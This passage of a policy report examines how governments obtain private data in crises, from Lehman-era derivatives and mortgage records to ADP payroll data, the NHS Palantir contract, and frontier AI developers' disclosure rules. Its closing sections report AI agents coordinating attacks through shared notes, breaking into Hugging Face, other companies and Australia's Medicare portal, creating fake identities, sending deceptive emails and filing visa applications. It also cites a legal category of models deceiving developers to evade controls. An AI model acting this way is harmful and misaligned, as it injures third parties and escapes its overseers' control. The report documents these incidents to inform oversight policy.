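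| Basis | Face value of swaps on Lehman | Payment due |
|---|---|---|
| Market estimate | $400 billion | $365 billion |
| All swaps in DTCC's registry | $72 billion | $66 billion |
| Registry after offsetting | $5.7 billion | $5.2 billion |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from dealers who had both bought and sold protection. Suppose a hedge fund sells $100 million of protection to a bank, which sells the same protection to an insurer. The two contracts add up to $200 million, but if Lehman fails, the bank passes the hedge fund's payment on to the insurer and neither gains nor loses.

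The voluntary registry had therefore held reassuring figures throughout a month of panic. DTCC could have published totals earlier without a law requiring it to, either on its own or under pressure from regulators. It began publishing weekly figures in November 2008. But outsiders could not check these totals, just as they could not check the mortgage industry's, and the totals did not show whether one firm owed most of the money.

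American International Group (AIG) shows the limits of a voluntary registry. The government rescued the insurer with an $85 billion loan on 16 September, after it had sold more protection on mortgage securities than it could afford to honour. Those contracts were custom-made and largely outside DTCC's registry, so the registry was of little help with AIG, where the danger was greater than people feared. It was informative about Lehman, where people had overestimated the danger.

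### Compulsory reporting after 2008

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to registries. Congress made this compulsory in the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of July 2010. Dealers began reporting interest-rate swaps and credit swaps on groups of companies at the end of December 2012. Credit swaps on a single company, the kind that had caused the panic over Lehman, came under a different regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They did not have to be reported until November 2021, 13 years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

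The early data were also so poor that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most swaps, could hardly use them, even though it had a legal right to them. Firms described the same kind of contract in different ways, and registries used different formats. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the commission, said that its staff could not find the "London Whale" in their files. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose huge positions had recently cost the bank over $6 billion.

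Congress also made it difficult to share the data with foreign regulators, even though a single trade in this market often involves two countries. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a foreign regulator could see a registry's data only after promising to cover the registry's legal costs arising from the data. Many regulators could not legally make such a promise. Congress repealed the requirement in December 2015, five years after creating it.

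The same law created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to collect and standardise data on the whole financial system. Its director can issue a subpoena to compel a financial company to provide data, but must first coordinate with the company's regulator and determine in writing that the office needs the data. These conditions stop several agencies from asking a bank for the same data, but they also give an office with no supervisory role a reason to avoid confrontation. The office appears never to have issued a subpoena.

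Instead the office used voluntary pilots and ordinary regulations. It did this for repo, the short-term lending against securities that had dried up for Lehman and other firms in 2008. In 2015 it ran a voluntary pilot to collect data on repo that two firms arrange directly with each other. The data were useful but covered only a few dealers on a few days. The office adopted a rule for centrally cleared repo in 2019 and one for direct trades in 2024, 14 years after Congress gave it the power to demand data. Even with that power, it had to choose definitions, consult the industry and build a system to receive the records.

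### The case for and against compulsion

Supporters of compulsory access argue, on weak evidence, that voluntary access is too slow. Google published its mobility figures faster than almost any legal route would have allowed, and government approvals delayed the World Bank's phone-data project more than reluctant companies did. Compulsion was faster in South Korea, where officials had the power before the epidemic and then built a system to use it, but it took years for American derivatives regulators, who also had the power.

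Their argument that companies can withdraw voluntary data has much better support. The free mobility data from Apple, Google and Facebook ended or declined in 2022, when the worst of the emergency was over in many countries, so the damage was probably limited. A future withdrawal could come at a worse time. The Data Act would prevent a sudden withdrawal during a declared emergency, although it would not make a company keep collecting data it no longer wanted.

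The strongest reason to compel companies to hand over data is that voluntary schemes leave gaps. AIG's contracts were largely missing from a voluntary registry, and HOPE NOW, the alliance of mortgage companies, had to estimate results for about a third of the market. American hospitals reported much more completely once their Medicare payments depended on it. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so the missing data is often what a government most needs.

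A government can coordinate data sharing and compel it at the same time, as the OCC did with mortgage data. Critics such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, would rather see governments offer incentives and coordinate voluntary sharing. They are right that coordination matters. The OCC's common definitions did much to make its mortgage data useful, while a lack of common definitions spoiled the early derivatives data. But incentives work best on companies that have little to lose from sharing, such as phone operators. They work poorly on an insurer that is hiding its losses or does not understand them.

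The critics' point about the burden of these demands is fair but easy to overstate. The US government estimated that its form would take each hospital an hour and a half a day, so 6,000 hospitals would have spent 9,000 hours a day on it. That is a serious burden in a pandemic, and a worse one if officials do not use the answers. A single request for an existing dataset is usually far less of a burden. The Data Act reduces the burden further by letting companies refuse to supply the same data twice for the same purpose and letting small firms claim their costs.

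Legal risk is an argument both for and against compulsion. A company that hands over customer data may face claims under privacy law, and data protection law overrides the Data Act wherever the two conflict. But voluntary sharing carries the same risk with less protection. A clear legal duty might have spared some of the World Bank's willing operators the legal review they did not want to pay for.

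South Korea tightened its rules on publishing patients' routes only after people had been identified and shamed. Data shared voluntarily can also be misused, and police in several countries used such mobility data to punish people for going out. But compulsion removes a safeguard, because a company that must comply cannot refuse a government it distrusts. A law that compels companies to share data therefore has to make up for this by limiting how the data is used, published and stored. The Data Act has such limits on paper.

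## Keeping or replacing a private source after the crisis

When a crisis ends, an agency that has come to use private data has to decide whether to renew the arrangement, build a public substitute or let its access lapse. Sometimes the company decides first, as Apple and Google did when they ended their mobility feeds in 2022. In other cases a replacement is ready, as when American hospitals went back to reporting to the CDC, whose network had never shut down. Mortgage data were harder to replace. After 2008 the US government built two large collections of its own, apparently never built a third that Congress had ordered, and kept buying from the same vendors.

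Renewal can make sense because a vendor that sells the same records to banks and investors spreads the cost over many customers. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, warns in an article for the IMF (2025) that a company could stop sharing its data or sharply raise the price, which would threaten the continuity of official statistics that use the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures jobs and prices, already uses company data instead of surveys for the prices of used cars, airline tickets and mobile phone contracts.

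### A test for dependence

Four questions help to show how far an agency depends on a source:

1. How many other sources could do the same job?
2. How long would it take to switch to one of them, or to build a replacement?
3. Who decides what the data measure, and who can change the definitions?
4. What rights does the agency have if the arrangement ends, such as notice, continued service or permission to keep old records?

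The time needed to replace a source matters mainly in relation to how long the supplier must keep providing data after the contract is terminated. If a replacement takes R months and the contract guarantees N months of service after either side ends it, the agency goes without data for R − N months if R is greater than N. Losing a source that takes two years to replace poses little risk if the supplier must keep it running for that long, but losing one overnight can do serious damage even if replacing it takes only three months.

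Counting alternatives can also mislead, since two vendors may get their records from the same few companies.

### Loan records direct from the banks

Since 2012 the Federal Reserve's RADAR unit has collected loan records from the largest banks every month in a report called the Y-14M. According to Gerardi, 29 firms sent about 21 million records on first mortgages, 6 million on home-equity loans and 541 million on credit cards each month in 2018–19. The first-mortgage file had grown to 2.2 billion records by January 2019.

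The banks also send a file for matching addresses, which helps staff find a first mortgage and a home-equity loan on the same house. The purchased data behind the Fed's 2005 presentation on housing risk did not link the two loans. The Fed now uses the banks' records in its stress tests. It chooses which fields the banks report, and they cannot raise the price or stop reporting, so the Fed's dependence is low on all four questions.

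The Y-14M covers only large banking companies, but nonbank firms now service more than half of American mortgage debt. To study the whole market, RADAR kept its McDash subscription, which by 2020 covered 160 million past and present loans. It also kept buying property records from CoreLogic and credit files from Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus.

### One mortgage in twenty

A 2008 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to survey the mortgage market every month. FHFA later built the National Mortgage Database with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010. The database covers almost every kind of lender but includes only 5 percent of their loans.

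Avery, Brevoort and colleagues (2015) explain in *National Mortgage Database* why the agencies did not simply buy a vendor's file. CoreLogic and Black Knight, which then owned McDash, each claimed to have data on more than 30 million active loans. But each collected the data from only about 25 servicers, with no assurance that those loans were typical. Each also lost track of a loan when a new servicer took it over. The credit bureaus seek data from servicers of all kinds, so their files cover nearly the whole market.

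FHFA signed a five-year contract with the credit bureau Experian in September 2012, after a competition. Experian drew a random one-in-twenty sample of the first mortgages in its files between January 1998 and June 2012, and it adds one in twenty new mortgages each quarter. The two agencies split the cost equally.

The contract restricts what they can do with the data:

- Experian does not pass on names, addresses or Social Security numbers, and every user promises not to try to identify a borrower.
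- Users can reach the data only through a server at FHFA or the CFPB.
- The agencies may admit staff from other federal agencies, the Federal Reserve, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. State regulators are not on the list.
- Nobody may use the database for enforcement against a particular servicer or lender.

To enforce the last restriction, the developers hide even the encrypted servicer numbers from users. An analyst who notices that a group of loans went to foreclosure unusually fast cannot see whether one servicer handled them all. Even if one had, the CFPB could not use the database against it. One argument for this rule is that servicers report to credit bureaus voluntarily and might become more reluctant if the records could lead to a prosecution. But regulators in 2008 badly wanted to know which servicers were failing their borrowers, and users of this database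 cannot find that out.

Experian's files also lacked basic facts such as the borrower's income, the value of the property and whether the interest rate was fixed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had many of these facts for the loans they bought or guaranteed. The agencies designed a way to add them without giving anyone a complete record with a name on it:

1. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give each loan an anonymous number. They send the numbers and the borrowers' names to Experian, and the numbers and the loan details to a separate unit at FHFA.
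2. Experian matches the names to its files. It passes the loan numbers, with a code for each borrower, to a second Experian team that cannot see names or credit records.
3. The second team gets the loan details from the FHFA unit and sends them, with the borrower codes but without the loan numbers, to the database's developers.

The developers then check that the two sets of loan details agree. This procedure protects privacy well, but it strengthens Experian's position, because only Experian has the table linking the codes to its borrower records. FHFA could hire Equifax or TransUnion, the third bureau, to draw a new sample, but it would struggle to keep tracking the loans it already had. Building the database was also slow. Avery and colleagues were still describing unfinished work in August 2015, almost three years after the contract and seven years after the law. The bureaus and servicers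 also agree on the reporting format between themselves, so the government does not control the underlying definitions.

Still, the sample seems good. For mortgages above $75,000, its quarterly estimates of new lending are usually within about 6 percent of the totals that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The sample excludes second mortgages, but borrowers' credit files include their other debts, so analysts should be able to see the kind of extra borrowing that the Fed missed in 2005.

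### The foreclosure database that Congress ordered

Section 1447 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 says that HUD and the CFPB "shall establish and maintain" a database of mortgage defaults and foreclosures and publish the information. The US Code's *Default and foreclosure database* (2018) lists the required contents, which include the percentages of loans that are more than 30 days late, more than 90 days late, in foreclosure, and larger than the value of the house. The agencies may publish figures for each census tract, an area of roughly 4,000 people.

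American Banker's *Should Mortgage Servicing Data Be a Public Utility?*, published around 2011, explains why the project was in trouble from the start. Congress had provided no money and set no deadline, and HUD officials expected the work to take several years. HUD might also have had to buy the records from CoreLogic and Lender Processing Services, McDash's owner at the time. A senior HUD official doubted that the vendors would sell, since free figures for every neighbourhood might make their products obsolete.

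Kyle Lundstedt of Lender Processing Services argued that the mortgage industry was already helping to pay for this data, so a public collection would waste money. Collecting everything twice would indeed be costly, but federal agencies were already paying several times for the same files because the licences restricted sharing. Richard Neiman, a former New York banking commissioner, said his department could not afford all the data it needed and could not borrow federal agencies' copies. When it did buy foreclosure data, it had to correct errors every quarter. New York eventually replaced the purchased count by requiring lenders to file foreclosure notices with the state.

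HUD and the CFPB appear never to have built the national version. Their duty to build it took effect by January 2013 at the latest and was still in the 2018 edition of the Code. But *Sources for Frequently Requested Foreclosure Statistics* (Berry 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, lists no such database.

The National Mortgage Database fills part of the gap, with late-payment rates for the country, the states and 100 metropolitan areas. It is too small to describe neighbourhoods. Suppose 5 percent of mortgages are seriously late. In a state with a million mortgages, the sample has about 50,000, and the margin of error is

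1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

In a census tract with 1,000 mortgages, the sample has only 50, and the margin of error grows to about 6 points. The estimate could easily be zero or 10 percent, so a city could not use it to decide which streets needed help.

### A loan number that stops at the lender

The Dodd-Frank Act also allowed the CFPB to require a universal loan identifier. In 2013, McCormick and Calahan were still arguing for one that would stay with a mortgage from application to final payment. The CFPB adopted a narrower version in 2015. Since January 2018, most lenders have had to include an identifier in their Home Mortgage Disclosure Act reports. It starts with a code for the lender and ends with two check digits that catch typing errors. A company that later buys the loan and has to report the purchase uses the same identifier.

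The loan identifier helps regulators follow a loan through the lending reports, which still do not show whether the borrower is paying. The rule does not require servicers to put the identifier in their payment records, and a refinanced mortgage gets a new one with no link to the old. In 2018 Congress also exempted many small lenders. McCormick and Calahan warned that links to public documents could reveal who the borrowers were, and the CFPB withholds the identifier from its public files for much the same reason. Many loans therefore still lack the link between the lender's file and the servicer's that was missing in 2008.

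The developers of the National Mortgage Database had to clean the records they drew from Experian. When a loan changes servicer, Experian may end up with two records that look like two mortgages. The developers removed these duplicates, along with stray second mortgages. In the main archive, they discarded about 15 percent of the records they had drawn.

### The same four private sources in 2023

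Berry lists five government sources and four private ones. The private sources are the same four that the Congressional Oversight Panel reviewed in 2009, though three are listed under new names.

| Source in 2009 | Name in Berry's 2023 guide | Coverage by the provider's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage Bankers Association survey | Mortgage Bankers Association | 40 million first mortgages |
| McDash | Black Knight | Most of the mortgage market |
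| LoanPerformance | CoreLogic | About 75 percent of foreclosure data |
| RealtyTrac | ATTOM | Counties with over 99 percent of the population |

HUD's own monthly housing indicators drew on ATTOM, Black Knight and the Mortgage Bankers Association. McDash changed owners again a few weeks after Berry's guide came out, when Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, bought Black Knight. ICE advertises that its customers get information roughly 45 days earlier than from other sources. It also sells software that servicers use to run their loans, which probably makes it harder for a rival to catch up.

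The government is nonetheless much less dependent on these companies than it was in 2009. If McDash disappeared, officials would lose speed and local detail, but the National Mortgage Database would still show national and state trends, and the Federal Reserve would still have the large banks' records. Officials can also now check a vendor's figures for the whole market, which HUD could not do in 2012.

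### The payroll data the Fed lost in 2025

ADP, a payroll company, had given the Federal Reserve weekly data on jobs and earnings since at least 2018, reportedly for free. The data covered about 20 percent of private-sector workers and were only a week old when they arrived, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) to the company.

The data had been very useful in the pandemic. The official jobs report of 3 April 2020 showed a loss of only 700,000 jobs, because its survey took place before most businesses closed. ADP's records showed large losses in late March, more than a month before the official figures did on 8 May. *Private Canaries* (Daly 2026), a presentation by the president of the San Francisco Fed, reproduces the chart that staff prepared for the Fed's interest-rate committee in April 2020.

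On 28 August 2025, Fed governor Christopher Waller argued for lower interest rates in *Let's Get On with It* (2025). He mentioned in a footnote that Fed staff used ADP's data to build their own weekly measure of employment, and that the latest estimates showed the job market getting worse. ADP then cut off the Fed's access to the data. Fortune (2025) dates this to late August, while Warren wrote that the exact timing was unclear. David Dayen first reported the cutoff in The American Prospect on 21 October, and Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) confirmed it two days later.

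ADP has not publicly explained its decision. Its chief economist, Nela Richardson, declined to elaborate on the suspension when reporters asked in late October, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*. Dayen's sources said the company was unhappy about Waller's disclosure, perhaps because its other clients had not known about the arrangement. That is plausible, since a television presenter had asked Richardson what the Fed knew that investors did not. But Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had already described the arrangement publicly in a 2019 speech, and Richardson herself pointed out that the Fed had mentioned ADP's data in public documents.

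A government shutdown began on 1 October and stopped the official jobs report, so the Fed lost its main source of jobs data and a useful backup from ADP within weeks of each other. Powell wrote to ADP asking for its data back. One of Dayen's sources detected a "whiff of desperation" in the letter.

On 28 October, as the Fed's interest-rate committee began a two-day meeting, ADP (2025) started publishing a weekly public estimate. The first one showed that private employers had added an average of 14,250 jobs a week in the four weeks to 11 October. The estimate was poorer than the data the Fed had been getting, because it was a four-week average, 17 days old, with no breakdown by industry, region or firm size. It was fairer to investors, who now saw it at the same time as officials. Neither ADP nor the Fed appears to have announced that the private feed resumed.

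It is hard to show that the loss changed policy. The committee cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, as analysts had expected. Officials could also use states' figures on unemployment claims and data from other companies, and Daly includes ADP among the private sources that helped fill the gap.

The episode was more worrying because private data work best alongside official data. In her IMF article, Sahm describes how she helped the Fed turn card payments handled by First Data into daily estimates of retail sales. The raw totals rose whenever First Data won new clients, even if shoppers were spending no more, so her team corrected them using the government's five-yearly Economic Census. ADP's public series has a similar weakness. It follows the official jobs count very closely over time, but in January 2026 the two differed by 3 million jobs.

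The Fed had other sources, but none as fast and detailed as ADP's records. It also controlled the definitions in its own weekly measure, but this didn't help once the records stopped. Above all, it seems to have had no right to advance notice. A three-month notice period starting in late August would have kept the data coming until late November, after the shutdown had ended and the delayed September jobs report had come out. ADP might have refused to agree to this without payment, in which case the Fed could have considered paying.

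### Palantir and England's health service

In England, the health service controlled its own data but came to rely on a company's software to combine them. In March 2020 NHS England, the body that runs the service, set up a COVID-19 data store to bring together figures on matters such as beds and ventilators. Palantir supplied software for it at a nominal fee of £1. The price soon rose:

| Date | Agreement with Palantir | Price |
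|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | First software for the data store | £1 |
| December 2020 | Two-year contract | About £23 million |
| June 2023 | Transition to a new platform | About £25 million |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, with partners | Up to £330 million over seven years |

The Federated Data Platform has a much wider purpose than the data store. According to Tom Powell's 2026 briefing for Parliament, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, the platform connects data held in different places and formats so that hospitals can, for example, schedule appointments or assess demand. Palantir leads a group of suppliers that includes the consulting firms Accenture and PwC.

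Critics have long suspected that Palantir took the £1 deal to help it win later NHS work. NHS England did hold a competition for the 2023 contract, so the first deal did not guarantee the later one. But by then Palantir had worked with the NHS for three years, and staff had built tools on its software. A rival therefore had to offer something good enough to justify the trouble of switching.

In its defence, NHS England says that it and the hospitals control the data, and that Palantir may process it only on their instructions and not for its own purposes. NHS England also says the platform helps hospitals fill gaps in operating schedules and send patients home sooner, and by 2025 it was crediting the platform with tens of thousands of extra operations. *WIN* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, dismisses the claimed benefits as "debunked". Marsden (2026), in *Palantir's controversial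 NHS contract*, reports that MPs and doctors dispute the platform's value. It is difficult to tell how many of the extra operations were due to the platform, because hospitals were trying to cut waiting lists in many ways at once. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report is not due until 2029.

A break clause allowed the government to leave the contract in early 2027, after its first three years. In June 2026 the government was reviewing the whole contract under growing political pressure to use the clause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). Two parliamentary committees called for the contract to end. *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) made the same case in November and also attacked the political views of Palantir's co-founder Peter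 Thiel. Those views may affect whether patients trust the platform, but they have little effect on how hard it is to replace.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run for two more years and end in 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warning against being "locked into any single technology". The next contract will emphasise open standards, which should make it easier to move data and tools between suppliers. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid for it. Palantir welcomed the decision as good news for patients. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, written for the legal campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) saw a possible step forward but complained that ministers could have ended the contract immediately.

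The government waited in order to protect continuity of care. This reason deserves some weight, because hospitals use the platform daily and a sudden loss could delay treatment. But *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports Foxglove's claim that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If that is right, ministers could have ended the contract in March 2027 and kept support until March 2029, when the extended contract is due to end. The extension would then have given them little extra time, though support after termination might cover less than the full service.

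Even the new timetable is tight. The formal search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts in July, it would end in January 2029, leaving about two months to move the hospitals to a new system, but a start in October or later would push the end past the expiry of Palantir's contract. Good Law Project says the transition process begins in January 2027, so some of the preparation may happen before the search. Otherwise the government may need to extend Palantir's contract again, even though it is trying to depend less on the company.

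## Getting capability information from frontier AI developers

When ADP stopped sending payroll data to the Federal Reserve in 2025, officials still had other employment data. Governments have fewer substitutes for what frontier AI developers know about their own models. California and the European Union require developers to disclose some of this information, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on developers agreeing to share it.

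### What developers know first

Developers hold at least five kinds of information that governments want and mostly lack.

| Information | What it could tell a government |
|---|---|
| Test results on unreleased models | Whether the next model can find software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon |
| Internal deployment, the use of a model within the company before or without public release | Which models are already at work, and what they have access to |
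| Incidents | When a model has evaded its developer's controls or broken into somebody's computers |
| Share of research done by AI | Whether AI is speeding up the development of its successors |
| Usage data | How many people use a model, for what, and how often they try to misuse it |

Current laws concentrate on the first three and appear to require little about the last two.

Internal deployment can give a company a long head start. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic restricted access to the model when it released it in April 2026, and the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release,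 according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, already had an agreement with Anthropic and may have seen this one early. Most other governments had no such agreement.

Outsiders usually learn about incidents from the companies too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises an account that OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. In early May, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were struggling with security tests involving an unreleased model. They began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository to share partly working attacks and divide up the work. The incident ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the week of the conference, Meta became the third major developer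 to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety tests.

A government with access to the models can discover such behaviour itself, without waiting for a company to report it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing two models in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The count is a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

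### What the law requires

Six channels carried information from developers to American or European authorities in December 2026, or were about to.

| Channel | What developers provide | Recipient | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | The public for the framework, the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Incidents within 15 days, summaries every three months | $1 million per violation |
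| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | The public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Risk assessments, serious incidents, access for testing | European AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
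| Agreements with CAISI | Models to test | CAISI | Before release | None, voluntary |
| Federal framework of August 2026 | Nearly finished models to test | Several federal bodies | Up to 30 days before release | None, voluntary |
| Federal instruction of October 2026 | Security incidents | A White House task force | No deadline announced | None announced |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, explains that the state lets companies design their own precautions because they have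 most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that it can check.

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the reporting rules for laboratory staff. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is one of the few rules anywhere aimed at models that the public has not seen, but three months is a long time in this industry. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on a random day and announces it six weeks later, as Anthropic did at the earliest with Mythos Preview. If summaries are due every 13 weeks, the chance that one falls due in those six weeks is

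6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46 percent

So the public would hear about the model before the state's next summary was due more often than not.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers death or injury from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report under that part of the definition. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. This exemption is sensible, because otherwise the most careful testers would have the most to report, but it leaves some of the most interesting results out of incident reports.

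If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. This protection could be valuable because the Office of Emergency Services otherwise has few ways to notice when a company fails to send a report.

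Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation of models but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement in a similar law, SB 315, which it had recently approved as of CSIS's June 2026 comparison. The federal government has tried to get rid of such state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with lighter national rules.

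The European Union's AI Act reaches more companies. Its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in another way.

The deadline for a European incident report depends on the harm:

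- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Its reports must identify the root cause.

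The Code also requires independent evaluation of new models, unless a model is at least as safe as an earlier one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before release. Evaluators may need to see the model's written reasoning and internal activity, and to use a version with minimal safeguards. Someone with access only to a model's public version can't easily tell whether it is unable to do something dangerous or refuses to. The European AI Office can also ask a developer for information or for access to run its own tests, and companies that have not signed the Code can expect more of these requests. No American agency has a comparable general power over frontier developers.

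The maximum fines differ far more than the deadlines. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue concealed a reportable incident, California could fine it up to $1 million (0.01 percent of revenue), and the European Union could fine it up to $300 million (3 percent). But the AI Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the EU's larger fines are still mostly untested.

### Testing by agreement in Washington

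CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before Mythos Preview appeared. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Under these agreements, CAISI assesses what the models can do and what that means for national security before their public release. It cannot require a developer to provide a model if the developer decides to stop taking part.

Alarm over Mythos Preview also led to the August 2026 framework. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had talked about a process to prove future models safe before release. President Trump's June order made the process voluntary. Officials spent two months on the details and presented them at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to take part.

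The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so its contents are known mainly from Nolan's sources and other press reports. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not share, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used for that decision may be classified.

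Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but the government sees the model late. On Mythos Preview's timetable, a developer would have been using its model for at least 12 days before a full 30-day review began (42 − 30). During the review, the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, which would be a rare restriction on internal deployment.

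The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The government can download and test these models after release, but it gets no advance warning.

On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). He prefers "super intelligence", which is why the task force he set up is called the Super Intelligence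 Force.

The task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the defence official responsible for the reporting system, had not yet built it in mid-October. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until it does, developers have to guess which incidents they must report and what would happen if they didn't.

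### Who gets to test first

AISI is far better funded than CAISI, but it also depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, it briefly depended on Washington's too. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the companies shared them with AISI. The story came from Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

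A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before allies received the models. This makes some sense, because if a model can find flaws in American government software, officials will want to fix them before more people get access to it. But AISI's testers look for dangers that threaten everyone, and a delay gives them less time to find any before release.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that access was limited at first to American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American official said the policy was to test every new frontier model in the United States first. Both statements can be true if American agencies finished testing GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release.

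On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to Reuters by then. Even so, Britain had gone without early access to an important model under an arrangement between an American company and the American government, and it had no contract or law to invoke. Washington had used a firmer method earlier in the year, when it issued an export-control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

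A second dispute concerns CAISI's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

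Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what AISI gets. The critics' fear is harder to dismiss because CAISI no longer publishes its reports on how safely AI systems perform. It stopped some time before August, when members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the White House chooses to announce.

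### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

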